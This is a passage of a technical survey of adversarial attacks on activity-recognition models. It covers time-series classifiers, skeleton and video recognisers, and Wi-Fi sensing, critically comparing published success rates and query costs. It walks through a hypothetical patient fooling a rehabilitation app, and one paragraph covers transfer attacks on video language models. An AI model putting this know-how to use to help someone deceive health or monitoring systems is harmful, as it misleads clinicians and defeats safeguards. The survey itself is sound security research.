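In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues tried all three on UWave, which contains accelerometer recordings of eight hand gestures. They also tested a surrogate trained on the target's outputs, two white-box attacks, and their own query attack, BlackTreeS. They ran each attack on 88 test series with a budget of 0.3, aiming to make the target output a chosen label. The first two targets in the table are recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time. The next two are convolutional, and the last uses self-attention, which compares all the time steps with one another.

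| Attack | BiRNN | LSTM | CNN | TCN | Self-attention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (white-box) | 15.9% | 11.4% | 43.2% | 23.9% | 35.2% | 25.9% |
| PGD (white-box) | 22.7% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 41.6% |
| Surrogate | 2.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| NES | 1.1% | 5.7% | 17.1% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| SPSA | 14.8% | 19.3% | 98.9% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 45.0% |
| AutoZOOM | 18.2% | 19.3% | 100.0% | 56.8% | 67.1% | 52.3% |
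| BlackTreeS | 26.1% | 27.3% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 57.5% |

Ding and colleagues introduce the problem with figures of 2.3% for the surrogate and 100%, 18% and 67% for query attacks. The 2.3%, or two series out of 88, is the surrogate's worst result and applies only to the BiRNN. The surrogate reached 33.0% on the CNN, more than half of PGD's score, but it scored far below AutoZOOM on every target.

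They attribute the surrogate's failure to the variety of time-series models, which makes it hard for one network to imitate another. That is plausible, but they don't say what architecture the surrogate had or how many answers it learned from, and a poorly trained surrogate would have failed too. The task was also harder than that of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who counted any wrong label as a success.

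More surprisingly, the query attacks AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS, which use only the model's scores, did better on average than PGD, which uses its exact gradients. An attacker with the weights could run the same query attacks, so the PGD results are not the best that a white-box attacker could achieve. The perturbation budgets may also have been unequal, because the published BlackTreeS algorithm limits the size of each update but does not explicitly limit the total change after several updates.

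### Why recurrent networks resisted

None of the attacks worked well against the two recurrent networks. Ding and colleagues argue that these networks' many non-linear operations, such as products of two inputs, make gradient estimates inaccurate when the attacker perturbs the whole series at once.

Their example is the function $x_1 x_2$. Its gradient at the point (3, 1) is (1, 3), but a nudge in the direction (1, −1) gives the estimate (−2, 2), whose first number has the wrong sign. A nudge in the direction (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and the average of the two estimates equals the true gradient. The error therefore comes from trying too few directions, and a linear function with the same gradient would also produce it. With 945 numbers in a UWave series and 100 directions per estimate, the error could be large for any network.

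Another possible cause, suggested by Ding and colleagues' measurements, is that these recurrent networks seem to be hard to push towards a chosen gesture even with the right gradient, perhaps because the gradient changes quickly as the input changes. Estimates made by nudging all positions at once found the 50 most influential positions in a series with 76.4% accuracy on the BiRNN and 75.4% on the CNN. The estimates were therefore about equally good on both networks, even though the BiRNN resisted the attack and the CNN never did. PGD, which doesn't have to estimate the gradient, also succeeded on only 22.7% of series against the BiRNN.

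This would matter to the patient with the rehabilitation app. If the server runs a recurrent network, neither a surrogate nor a query attack looks very promising, at least with these methods.

### Searching for the readings that matter

BlackTreeS estimates each entry of the gradient separately, which is more accurate than nudging everything at once, but only for the time steps that seem to matter. To find them, it divides the series into regions and nudges each region in turn. The score of a region from time $t_1$ to $t_2$ is

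$$s_{t_1:t_2} = \left|\frac{J(x+h\,e_{t_1:t_2}) - J(x)}{h}\right|,$$

where $e_{t_1:t_2}$ is 1 throughout the region and 0 elsewhere. The attack keeps the 20 highest-scoring regions, splits each into four, and scores the pieces. It continues until the regions are single time steps. Then it estimates the gradient at those steps and changes the readings there. If the target still gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, the search starts again and adds more steps, up to a maximum of 100.

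The search can miss influential positions when raising the first half of a region helps the attack and raising the second half hurts it, because the two effects may cancel and make the region look unimportant. The region scores found the 50 most influential positions with an accuracy of 81% to 88%, compared with 92% to 96% when every position was tested separately.

Ding and colleagues give no query totals, but they report that the number of queries grows as $K D \log_D T$, where $K$ is the number of regions kept, $D$ is the number of pieces in each split and $T$ is the number of time steps. If the formula is read as an exact count, one search with $K=20$, $D=4$ and $T=315$ takes about 330 queries. Testing all 945 numbers separately would take nearly three times as many. Several searches could bring the total for one gesture to well over a thousand.

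The choice of time steps made a large difference: when BlackTreeS changed the same number of steps but chose them at random, its average success on UWave fell from 57.5% to 27.5%. Its advantage over AutoZOOM was smaller. On the BiRNN, for example, BlackTreeS succeeded on 26.1% of series and AutoZOOM on 18.2%, a difference of seven series. BlackTreeS was also much harder to catch with an autoencoder-based detector, and avoiding detection was one of its main purposes.

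### Query attacks on an activity dataset

In *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models* (2022), Shen, Yao and colleagues used four datasets, covering activity recognition, spoken Arabic, EEG and driving. They made 14,735 attempts on the activity data. That equals five attempts for each of 2,947 windows, which is consistent with trying every wrong label on a test set with six activities.

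Shen and colleagues started from ZOO, an earlier query attack on images that picks one input value at a time and estimates its gradient with two queries. ZOO uses a step of 0.0001, and they found that on time series this often gave an estimate of exactly zero, which wasted the queries. Their first improvement begins with a large step and shrinks it whenever the estimate is zero. A large step could also help against a server that rounds its probabilities, since a tiny step would often leave the returned probabilities unchanged.

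Two further improvements concern which readings to change. The first starts from a successful perturbation, removes its smallest change, adjusts the remaining changes to keep the attack working, and repeats this until the attack fails, leaving a perturbation that changes few readings. The second gives more weight to positions that have had a large influence so far. An attacker with many windows to alter carries these weights over from each successful attack to the next window.

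With a limit of 2,000 queries per attempt, ZOO reached the chosen label in 50% of cases on average and AutoZOOM in 60%. With all the improvements combined, the attack succeeded in 76% of cases and used 29% fewer queries than ZOO and 25% fewer than AutoZOOM. These averages cover ten combinations of dataset and network. Shen and colleagues show the activity results only in charts. In these charts, ZOO's success rate drops sharply on the last six combinations, one of which pairs an activity dataset with an FCN.

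The experiments don't include a surrogate, so they can't show whether one would have done better. They show that an attacker who can query the target freely can often make it predict a chosen activity label, whereas the success rate of targeted transfer between accelerometer datasets was usually close to zero.

### A generator that needs the target's gradients

Like Karim's method, *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, August 2026) trains a generator that alters a new series in a single pass. The paper first describes a black-box setting in which the attacker has no access to the target's weights and can't compute its gradients. But the main generator learns by passing its altered series through the target and following the target's gradients back, and the paper later states explicitly that this requires white-box access.

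A second, distilled version trains the generator to copy stored perturbations. This training doesn't use the target's gradients, but the iterative attack that produced the perturbations did. Both versions therefore require access to the target's weights to create the generator, though not to use it afterward.

The tests covered three two-class datasets and three target networks, with budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. Across the nine combinations, an ordinary iterative gradient attack changed an average of 79.9% of predictions, compared with 70.8% for the one-pass generator and 73.7% for a version that applies the generator repeatedly. The generators' figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from several generator designs.

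The iterative gradient attack changed only 11.3% of the predictions of an LSTM trained on household power data, compared with 36.1% for the single-step attack and 67.4% for the repeated generator. This resembles the result for the recurrent networks in the BlackTreeS experiments. The LSTM was not robust to the other two attacks, so the iterative attack's low score reflects the gradients it followed more than the model's robustness. A generator learns from many series at once, which may help it avoid directions that look good for only one of them.

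Baronov and colleagues also say that their generators transfer, but the evidence they describe is that a generator works when its architecture differs from the target's. Training a transformer-based generator through an LSTM and testing it on that same LSTM does not test transfer to another model. They publish no table of results on targets that were not used in training, so *GENADA* is evidence about fast white-box attacks but does not show how well a generator would do against an unknown model.

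### Transfer between current forecasting models

The best recent evidence on transfer between different architectures comes from forecasting, where a model predicts future values instead of a label. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) attacked four current models with quite different designs, using each in turn as the surrogate for the other three. The data covered electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic, and the attacker could change each value by up to 10%.

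One experiment shows that an attack's white-box score can be a poor predictor of how well it transfers. The attacks used TimesNet, a convolutional model, as the surrogate on the traffic data. The table shows how much each attack increased the mean squared error of the forecasts.

| Attack | TimesNet (white-box) | Average of the three other models |
|---|---|---|
| ADJM | 105.25% | −0.89% |
| FGSM | 85.88% | 0.17% |
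| PGD | 59.57% | −0.26% |
| MI-TGAM | 15.48% | 0.87% |

ADJM, an earlier forecasting attack, more than doubled the error of TimesNet but slightly improved the other models' forecasts. MI-TGAM, the new method from Su and colleagues, was by far the weakest of the four attacks on TimesNet and the strongest on the other models, although its 0.87% increase in error there is negligible.

MI-TGAM was weaker on TimesNet because it obeys a restriction that the other attacks in the table ignore. Forecasting models read overlapping windows, so the same measurement appears in many inputs. Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each window and may add 5% to a measurement in one window while subtracting 5% from it in the next. Nobody could do that to a real sensor, which records each value once. Su and colleagues require one change per measurement, and they choose it by adding up the gradients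 from every window that contains that measurement:

$$G_t = \sum_{i\,:\,t \in \text{window } i} \nabla_{v_t} J(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i),$$

where $v_t$ is the measurement at time $t$. The attack then applies momentum to $G_t$ in the usual way.

Attacks that were not designed for this restriction lose most of their effect under it. When Su and colleagues kept only one of FGSM's conflicting changes for each measurement, chosen at random, the attack's effect on TimesNet fell from 85.88% to 3.8%. Under the same restriction, MI-TGAM raised the white-box error, averaged over all four models, by 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on the consumption data and 9.5% on the traffic data. In transfer attacks, its average increases on the same datasets were 6.48%, 7.99% and 2.09%, compared with 4.31%, 4.14% and 0.58% for the ordinary momentum attack.

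Adding up gradients over many windows probably helps transfer for the same reason that random transformations do. The patient, who doesn't know where the app's windows start, could add up gradients over many possible starting points. Su and colleagues plan to extend the method to classification.

The recurrent model SegRNN was the best surrogate, with the highest average transfer on all three datasets and more than twice TimesNet's average on the transformer data. So a recurrent network can be a good surrogate, but recurrent classifiers were difficult targets in the gesture experiments. These results should be read with caution because a rise in forecasting error doesn't correspond to any particular rate of changed labels. Transfer was also weak even though all four models learned from the same data.

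### When a surrogate is the better choice

A query attack needs new queries for every input, while a surrogate needs them only during training, or not at all if the attacker has suitable data. This difference hardly matters for a single recording, but it matters a great deal for the patient's afternoon of sitting. At 300 queries for each of about 5,600 windows, the patient would need 1.7 million queries, and an app that labels only live windows would take about 50 days to answer them. The app could answer 800 queries in about half an hour, and the patient could then use a surrogate trained on those answers to alter every window.

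BlackTreeS and the attacks by Shen and colleagues use the classifier's scores, but many apps show only the recognised activity. Harford and colleagues trained their black-box student models using only labels. An attacker who gets no usable output from the classifier has to rely on a surrogate trained on other data.

Queries are better when the attacker can resubmit the same recording, receives scores, and needs one particular label. They show how the real target responds, so the attacker doesn't have to guess its architecture or training data. In the gesture experiments against the self-attention network, AutoZOOM reached the chosen label on 67.1% of series, compared with 6.8% for the surrogate. The advantage depends on the query method, though, because NES also used queries and did worse than the surrogate on average.

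A surrogate is most likely to work when the attacker will accept any wrong label and has data much like the target's, as in the tests on the 85 datasets. An attacker who can make a few queries can also use the answers to choose among several surrogates, as Maho and colleagues did. The patient could sensibly try this first if the server accepts uploaded recordings, since even a handful of answers would show whether it labels the perturbed windows "walking".

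## Attacks on skeleton and video recognition

A camera system can recognise activities from a skeleton instead of the picture. A depth camera, a motion-capture studio or a pose estimator (a network that finds joints in an image) gives the position of each joint in every frame. The classifier uses only those positions, so lighting and background matter much less. With 25 joints and three coordinates per joint, one frame is 75 numbers and a 60-frame motion is 4,500.

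Most recent skeleton classifiers, including ST-GCN, 2s-AGCN, MS-G3D and CTR-GCN, are graph convolutional networks, which treat joints as points and bones as the links between them. Researchers usually test them on NTU 60, which covers 60 actions filmed with a Kinect depth camera, on its 120-action extension NTU 120, or on HDM05, a smaller and cleaner motion-capture dataset.

### Keeping the motion plausible

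Small changes are easier to see in a skeleton than in a photograph. If an attacker moves one joint by 1 cm in a single frame of a 30-frame-per-second recording, the joint has to jump out and back within two frames. This adds an acceleration of 18 m/s², nearly twice that of gravity, and a viewer sees a twitch. The bones attached to that joint may also change length by up to 1 cm, which real bones can't do. A plausible perturbation has to move neighbouring joints together, and smoothly over time.

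Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, wrote these requirements into the loss that their attack minimises:

$$L = 0.4\,L_c + 0.6\,\big(0.3\,l_{\text{dyn}} + 0.7\,l_{\text{bone}}\big), \qquad l_{\text{dyn}} = 0.6\,\|q-\hat{q}\|_2^2 + 0.4\,\|\ddot{q}-\ddot{\hat{q}}\|_2^2.$$

Here $q$ is the original motion, $\hat{q}$ is the altered one, and two dots mean acceleration. The term $L_c$ falls as the classifier's prediction moves away from the original one, and $l_{\text{bone}}$ measures changes in bone length. The attack keeps accelerations close to those of the original motion because making them small would flatten a jump. The full version also gives the spinal joints twice the weight of the others, since viewers notice jitter in the torso most.

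Wang and colleagues recruited 37 people to judge the results. When viewers saw an altered motion next to its original, they failed to spot the change 81.9% of the time. They also preferred SMART's motions to those from a loss that limited only joint positions, even though SMART generally moved the joints further. The size of a perturbation therefore doesn't reliably predict how visible it is in a skeleton, and a small $L_\infty$ budget doesn't guarantee natural-looking motion.

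### Transfer that depends on the pair of models

When SMART had access to the target's weights, it caused a wrong label in an average of at least 96% of cases on each of three datasets. Wang and colleagues tested transfer between three NTU 60 classifiers, using each in turn as the surrogate for the other two. They counted only motions that the classifiers had recognised correctly before the attack.

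| Surrogate | Target: DGNN | Target: 2s-AGCN | Target: AS-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGNN | – | 90.6% | 7.24% |
| 2s-AGCN | 98.37% | – | 98.10% |
| AS-GCN | 10.90% | 91.17% | – |

Adversarial examples transferred nearly perfectly to and from 2s-AGCN but poorly between DGNN and AS-GCN. Wang and colleagues suspect that the decision boundaries of 2s-AGCN overlap with those of both other models. Input type can't fully explain the pattern, because DGNN and 2s-AGCN both use bones as well as joints, yet examples made on 2s-AGCN transferred just as well to AS-GCN, which uses only joints. A stricter version of the attack, which pushed the true label out of the surrogate's top five predictions, raised the transfer scores by about two points at most.

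Later tests of SMART gave very different results. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, used 2s-AGCN as the surrogate and MS-G3D as the target. The attack succeeded on 88.7% of HDM05 motions but only 3.1% of NTU 60 motions. With a recurrent surrogate, the success rate on NTU 60 was 99.3%. Transferred attacks rarely produced the attacker's chosen label, and the highest targeted success rate was 30.3%.

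In *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, Lu, Wang and colleagues found even weaker transfer on NTU 60. Versions of SMART changed 1.7% to 3.0% of labels when transferred between pairs of 2s-AGCN, ST-GCN and MS-G3D.

This is probably partly because SMART's perturbations were tiny in that test. Lu and colleagues compute an index from changes in position, bone length and acceleration. SMART's examples scored between about 1 and 3, while attacks that continued for 400 iterations at a budget of 0.01 scored between 66 and 132. SMART seems to have stopped soon after it fooled the surrogate, as smallest-change attacks do.

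### A smoother surrogate

*TASAR* attributes weak transfer to the shape of the surrogate's loss. It plots how the loss changes as a trained model's weights are shifted in two random directions. The plots for skeleton classifiers are much more jagged than the one for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. CTR-GCN has a smoother loss than ST-GCN and is also a better surrogate.

This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that smoothness helps image attacks transfer, but the evidence is weaker. The comparison is by eye and covers few models. It also varies the weights, whereas transfer depends directly on how the loss changes with the input.

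*TASAR* uses a Bayesian approach, attacking many plausible sets of weights at once. Doing this for a whole skeleton classifier greatly increases the number of parameters. An earlier Bayesian attack needed 255.57 million parameters for a surrogate that normally has 12.78 million.

TASAR leaves the trained surrogate $f$ unchanged and adds small two-layer networks $g_k$ after it:

$$\text{logits}_k(x) = f(x) + g_k\big(f(x)\big).$$

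By default, TASAR adds three networks with only 12,000 parameters in total. It trains each one to classify well even when noise shifts its weights in the worst direction, which favours flat regions of the loss. For the attack, TASAR draws 20 noisy copies of each network and sums the gradients from all 60.

All 60 versions take only the logits of the same frozen surrogate as input. They can combine the scores for different activities in different ways, but they can't use a feature that the surrogate never learned. This may be why extra versions helped so little. On NTU 60 with ST-GCN as the surrogate, the basic iterative method fooled four other graph networks 12.7% of the time on average. Adding one network without weight noise raised this to 40.2%, and using all 60 versions raised it to 44.2%.

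TASAR also changes how the attack treats time. An ordinary gradient considers each frame separately, so it may push a joint left in one frame and right in the next. Following Lu and colleagues, TASAR fits a simple model that predicts each frame from the one before it, $x_t = A_t x_{t-1} + B_t$ plus noise. The gradient for a frame then includes its predicted effect on the next:

$$\Big(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{t-1}}\Big)_{\text{motion}} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{t-1}} + A_t\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_t}.$$

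For a coordinate that hardly changes, $A_t$ is about 1. If the gradient is +0.2 in one frame and −0.5 in the next, the earlier frame's combined gradient is −0.3, so the attack now pushes both frames in the same direction. A second model uses the previous two frames to capture acceleration. The attack steps along a weighted sum of the ordinary gradient and the two motion gradients.

It isn't clear how much the motion gradient adds. A chart in *TASAR* shows it improving success throughout, but in the table meant to show the attack without it, the row for the default 60 versions has exactly the same figures as the main results for the full attack.

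The main tests used a budget of 0.01 per coordinate, which would be 1 cm if the coordinates are in metres. The table shows average untargeted success on NTU 60 across all targets except the surrogate. MIG is a recent image attack that combines momentum with integrated gradients, and STTFormer is a transformer.

| Surrogate | Basic iterative | Momentum | SMART | MIG | TASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
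| ST-GCN | 13.23% | 19.65% | 6.39% | 27.91% | 38.82% |
| MS-G3D | 21.96% | 16.69% | 13.75% | 31.04% | 41.11% |
| CTR-GCN | 24.68% | 31.32% | 9.85% | 37.38% | 46.44% |
| STTFormer | 15.72% | 15.36% | 11.02% | 19.94% | 32.71% |

TASAR averaged 35.5% across NTU 60 and NTU 120, about 8 points more than MIG and 23 more than SMART. But on NTU 120 with ST-GCN as the surrogate, the plain momentum attack did slightly better than TASAR, at 21.05% against 20.46%.

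The paper overstates its results when it concludes that they overturn the belief that skeleton attacks transfer poorly and depend heavily on the surrogate. Almost two thirds of the attempts still failed, and results varied widely between targets. With CTR-GCN as the surrogate on NTU 60, TASAR fooled MS-G3D on 66.74% of motions but the transformer SkateFormer on only 21.07%. None of the ten attacks in the benchmark is plain random noise, so some of the successes may have little to do with the direction of the perturbation.

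The advice on choosing a surrogate is also uncertain. *TASAR* recommends models that use both joints and bones, because MS-G3D transferred best. But CTR-GCN was a better surrogate than MS-G3D on both datasets with the basic iterative and momentum attacks.

Targeted attacks still transferred poorly. On NTU 60, TASAR produced the chosen label in an average of 6.8% to 9.3% of cases, depending on the surrogate, compared with at most 3.4% for the momentum attack. If a clinic used skeletons to check a patient's exercises, the patient might corrupt the record with such an attack but would be unlikely to make a particular exercise appear in it.

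### An attack without labels or a target

Training any of these surrogates requires labelled motions. Lu and colleagues attack the target model without using labels, queries or its training data, and they call this a hard no-box attack.

The attacker first trains an encoder by contrastive learning. The encoder receives two altered copies of the same motion, for example one with the pose transformed and one cut shorter, and learns to give them similar features while keeping the features of other motions apart. Motions of the same activity then tend to have similar features, even without labels.

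Next, they group the motions into 120 clusters and discard the 10 cluster centres closest to the motion they want to attack, since those may belong to the same activity. The attack raises the loss

$$J(x') = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(z(x'),\,z(x))}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z(x'),\,z(c_j))}},$$

where $z$ gives the encoder's features, $x$ is the original motion, $x'$ is the altered one and $c_j$ are the remaining centres. Raising $J$ pushes the motion away from its starting point and towards clusters that probably contain other activities. The attack adds momentum and the motion gradient that TASAR later adopted.

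At a budget of 0.01, the strongest version changed between 11.56% and 38.81% of labels on NTU 60, depending on the target. On HDM05, it changed between 3.59% (against SGN) and 53.41% (against MS-G3D). Attacking a labelled surrogate with SMART changed far more labels against MS-G3D on HDM05, at 86.95%, but fewer against SGN on NTU 60, at 26.03% compared with 38.81%.

These rates count every change of label, as in Zheng and colleagues' definition. The attacker also had more help than the name "no-box" suggests, because Lu and colleagues trained the encoder on the test set, which included the motions under attack and many others from the same cameras and action list. An attacker who collects unlabelled motions elsewhere would probably do worse. The motion gradient cut the deviation index of the basic iterative attack from 95.87 to 65.60, but the index doesn't measure whether a person would notice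 the change.

### Searching along the boundary with queries

BASAR, a query attack by Diao and colleagues, needs only the label that the target model predicts for each submitted motion. Like other label-only attacks, it starts from a misclassified input and moves it towards the original.

Each round has three steps. The attack first moves the current motion sideways in a random direction, staying at roughly the same distance from the original, to explore the boundary. It then moves straight towards the original $x$:

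$$x' \leftarrow x' + \beta\,(x - x').$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this covers a tenth of the remaining distance. If the target now gives the correct label, the attack shrinks the step and tries again.

The third step makes the motion natural. It converts joint positions into joint angles so that bones keep their lengths. It then finds the closest motion whose joints stay within human limits and whose angular accelerations resemble those of the original. If this correction restores the right label, the attack applies only part of it.

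BASAR succeeded in 100% of cases, but its search guarantees this by starting from a motion the target already misclassifies and never accepting one the target classifies correctly. More useful measures are how close the result comes to the original motion and how many queries that takes. The table shows average queries per motion.

| Target | HDM05, any wrong label | HDM05, chosen label | NTU 60, any wrong label | NTU 60, chosen label |
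|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 3,636 | 8,862 | 7,337 | 15,724 |
| MS-G3D | 3,722 | 9,111 | 14,640 | 23,227 |
| SGN | 974 | 277 | 623 | 260 |

The search soon stopped making progress against SGN, and the resulting HDM05 motions were much further from the originals than those for the other two targets, so SGN's low numbers don't mean that it was easy to fool. Diao and colleagues suggest that SGN resists small changes because it also uses the type of each joint.

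If every query were a two-second motion sent live, 23,227 of them would take nearly 13 hours, for a single adversarial example.

Diao and colleagues also argue that natural adversarial motions are common. On HDM05, 99.55% of the untargeted results against ST-GCN respected bone lengths and joint limits in every frame, compared with 0.13% against MS-G3D. On the noisier NTU 60 data, the figures were 4.68% for ST-GCN and 0.86% for MS-G3D, so whether the claim holds depends heavily on the model and the recordings.

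Fifty people judged untargeted adversarial examples from HDM05 by choosing between the correct label and the target model's wrong one. They chose the correct label 79.64% of the time overall, but only 67.47% of the time for motions made to fool SGN. Some of those motions may have come to look like another action. In a side-by-side test that excluded SGN, viewers failed to notice the change in 89.90% of cases. The figure for SMART on HDM05 was lower, at 80.83%, but the two studies used different people and different target models.

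### Natural motions from a diffusion model

Chang, Zhou and colleagues argued in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (June 2026) that earlier attacks leave visible noise because they compare an altered motion only with its own original. An altered motion can stay very close to the original and still be one that no human body would make.

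One attack uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic motions of a given class. The attacker picks a wrong class at random. At each iteration, the attack adds noise to both the original and the altered motion, then runs a single denoising step on each. It conditions the network on the true class for the original and on the wrong class for the altered motion, then uses the difference between the two results to update the altered motion. The attack doesn't use a surrogate classifier, but the diffusion model needs labelled motions for training, just as a surrogate would.

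The black-box test used 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset with 100 styles of movement. The attack checked the target only once, at the end. Each competing attack used the other three classifiers as surrogates in turn. The table shows averages over four targets. Lower is better for both quality measures. Jerkiness is based on the fourth derivative of joint position.

| Attack | Success | Jerkiness | Bone-length variation |
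|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 41.67% | 68.18 | 10.64 |
| SMART | 41.76% | 64.18 | 5.03 |
| TASAR | 45.70% | 52.50 | 4.82 |
| MIG | 64.88% | 339.51 | 53.69 |
| Diffusion attack | 97.49% | 17.34 | 4.48 |

MIG beat TASAR here, which reverses the order in TASAR's own tests, probably because MIG distorted the motions far more than the other attacks did. The attacks had the same limit of 2,000 iterations but no common perturbation budget. All the targets also used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input, and the noise may have caused some errors by itself. None of these rates is comparable with the 35.5% from the TASAR benchmark.

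The diffusion attack's lead in success and smoothness is large and holds for every target. Its lead in keeping bone lengths steady comes entirely from one target, FR-Head. SMART and TASAR both kept bone lengths steadier against the other three.

An attack that steers a motion towards another class might change the motion's style, which would make the new label correct. Chang and colleagues gave volunteers mixed batches of original and altered motions with the same label and asked which ones looked attacked. The volunteers picked out the motions altered by Chang and colleagues' own method least often. A motion with an obviously different style would probably have stood out, so this result is some evidence that the method preserves style, but nobody asked the volunteers to name the style.

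The attack is also fast when it is allowed to check the target model's label after every iteration. It took 1.72 seconds per motion at 0.07 seconds per iteration, which implies about 25 queries per motion. BASAR used hundreds or thousands of queries, though on other datasets.

### From video frames to the activity label

All of these attacks edit joint coordinates after the camera system has produced them, which a patient in front of a clinic's camera can't do. Diao and colleagues point out that a person could in theory perform a natural adversarial motion, but doing so precisely enough would be very hard.

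In *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (September 2026), Mroczek and Kepski attacked the video frames from which a pose estimator extracts the skeleton, rather than the skeleton itself. They wanted to know whether errors in the pose would cause errors in the activity label.

This query attack targets the pose estimator. It scores each attempt by object keypoint similarity, which is 1 when two poses match exactly and falls towards 0 as the joints move apart. In each of 15 iterations, the attack tries 30 random changes of equal size and keeps the one that lowers the similarity most. The final perturbation for each frame becomes the starting point for the next. The attack uses at most 902 queries per frame, or about 54,000 for a 60-frame clip.

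The tests used four pose estimators, one action recogniser and sports videos from the Penn Action dataset. The random noise in the table had the same perturbation budget and number of queries as the attack.

| Pose estimator | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.03% | 72.85% | 78.06% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.52% | 66.30% | 72.38% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.80% | 69.87% | 72.53% |
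| YOLO-Pose S | 71.73% | 57.87% | 65.33% |

Pose errors occasionally change the predicted label. Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, and for the two YOLO estimators, random noise alone caused at least about half of the drop. Videos whose label changed tended to have less accurate poses even before the attack.

ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 work on a box that a separate detector draws around each person, and much of the damage came from the detector missing the person. With ResNet-50, the attack raised the number of missed detections from about 5 to 16 per video. When Mroczek and Kepski used the boxes from the clean frames instead, the loss of pose similarity fell from 0.132 to 0.054.

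The attack did not target the activity label, so one that did might cause far more errors. However, the attacker needs access to the estimated joints, which a finished product may not expose. The recogniser was also not trained on Penn Action, and one trained on the sports in that dataset might be harder to fool. The perturbations were probably visible, since the altered frames scored only about 0.7 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical.

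### Image models as surrogates for video

Many recognisers classify the video directly, without a skeleton. To attack these models, *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs as surrogates, rather than a video model.

An image classifier has no output for "throwing a baseball", so there is no activity label to attack. Wei and colleagues attack the features in a middle layer instead. For each frame $x^i$, they solve

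$$\min_{\delta}\; \cos\big(z(x^i+\delta),\, z(x^i)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $z$ now gives the image model's features. A classifier recognises an activity when the features line up with the weights for that activity, so turning the features away from their original direction lowers the score for the correct label. The attack treats the frames one by one and then puts them back in order.

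An attack built on image models also works on video models because the early layers of the two are similar. Wei and colleagues compared the features of both on 400 videos and found them similar to some extent, with or without a perturbation. Against six video recognisers, the attack succeeded on average in 77.88% of cases on Kinetics-400, which has 400 human actions, and 65.68% on UCF-101, which has 101. The attacker needed no video model, video labels or queries.

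Attacks on language models that answer questions about videos now use the same idea. These models process only a sample of the frames, so perturbing a frame they skip has no effect. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) found that an earlier attack, which altered only key frames with a lot of motion, often altered frames the model didn't sample. Extending the perturbation to the whole video improved transfer.

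*FeatureFool* (2025) also uses feature maps and makes no queries, partly because an iterative attack on a video language model can take several hours. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) returns to a video surrogate, an open-source encoder that the attacker can download. The attack fools recognisers and language models built on such encoders, without access to their training data or outputs. Cong and colleagues' attack uses public EEG encoders in a similar way. The paper also stresses disrupting the motion between frames, which an image model can't represent because it processes each frame separately.

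## Delivering perturbations to Wi-Fi, radar and worn sensors

Changing what a sensor measures is much harder than editing a stored recording. Someone editing a recording can see all of it, take as long as they like, and know that the classifier will receive exactly what they saved. With a live sensor, a 2.56-second window is complete only when its last reading arrives, and by then it is too late to alter the first. The attacker also usually doesn't know when the window starts, and a radio signal changes on its way to the receiver.

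*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) lists three assumptions behind an ordinary gradient attack on a radio classifier: the attacker knows the exact input, is synchronised with the transmitter, and knows the model. A surrogate only makes up for not knowing the model.

An attacker who can't see the input in advance can use a universal perturbation, a single fixed change meant to work on many inputs. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* tested such perturbations, at about 32% of the signal's size, on two Wi-Fi activity datasets. They fooled five networks an average of 59.1% of the time on one dataset and 72.3% on the other. The paper calls this a black-box attack, but it seems to have used the target's gradients to compute the perturbations.

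The same experiments then added constraints that imitate a real radio channel, which changes gradually across frequencies and over time and produces related signals at neighbouring antennas. The constrained attack therefore smooths its perturbation across frequencies and time and correlates it across antennas. This cut the success of the universal perturbations to 30.3% and 20.5%. Average success for transfer attacks fell from 8.8% to 3.5% on one dataset and from 14.4% to 5.0% on the other. The constraints only approximate a real channel, because these attacks changed CSI after the receiver had measured it and never sent a signal through the air.

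### Altering a router's preamble

GRAW does transmit its perturbations over the air. It is a privacy defence, so the "attacker" is the household's router and the "target" is the spying device.

Wi-Fi packets begin with a preamble, a signal that the router and the receiver both know in advance. If the router sends the preamble $s$ and the receiver gets $hs$ (ignoring noise), the receiver divides by $s$ to find $h$, the CSI for one frequency and one pair of antennas. GRAW makes the router send $s+b$ instead. The receiver still divides by $s$, so its estimate becomes

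$$\hat{h} = \frac{h\,(s+b)}{s} = h + h\,\frac{b}{s}.$$

If $h = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the receiver's estimate is 0.6, as though something in the room had moved. The router leaves the data after the preamble unchanged, but the receiver decodes it with the false estimate, so a large $b$ also damages communication.

To change the estimate in a particular way, the router needs $h$. It can measure $h$ from packets the other device sends back, because the channel is the same in both directions. But the measurement soon goes out of date. Kim and colleagues calculate that a 5 GHz channel stays roughly constant for 20 milliseconds when a person is moving at 1.5 metres per second, so GRAW needs a new perturbation up to 50 times a second.

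### A generator that sees a tenth of a second

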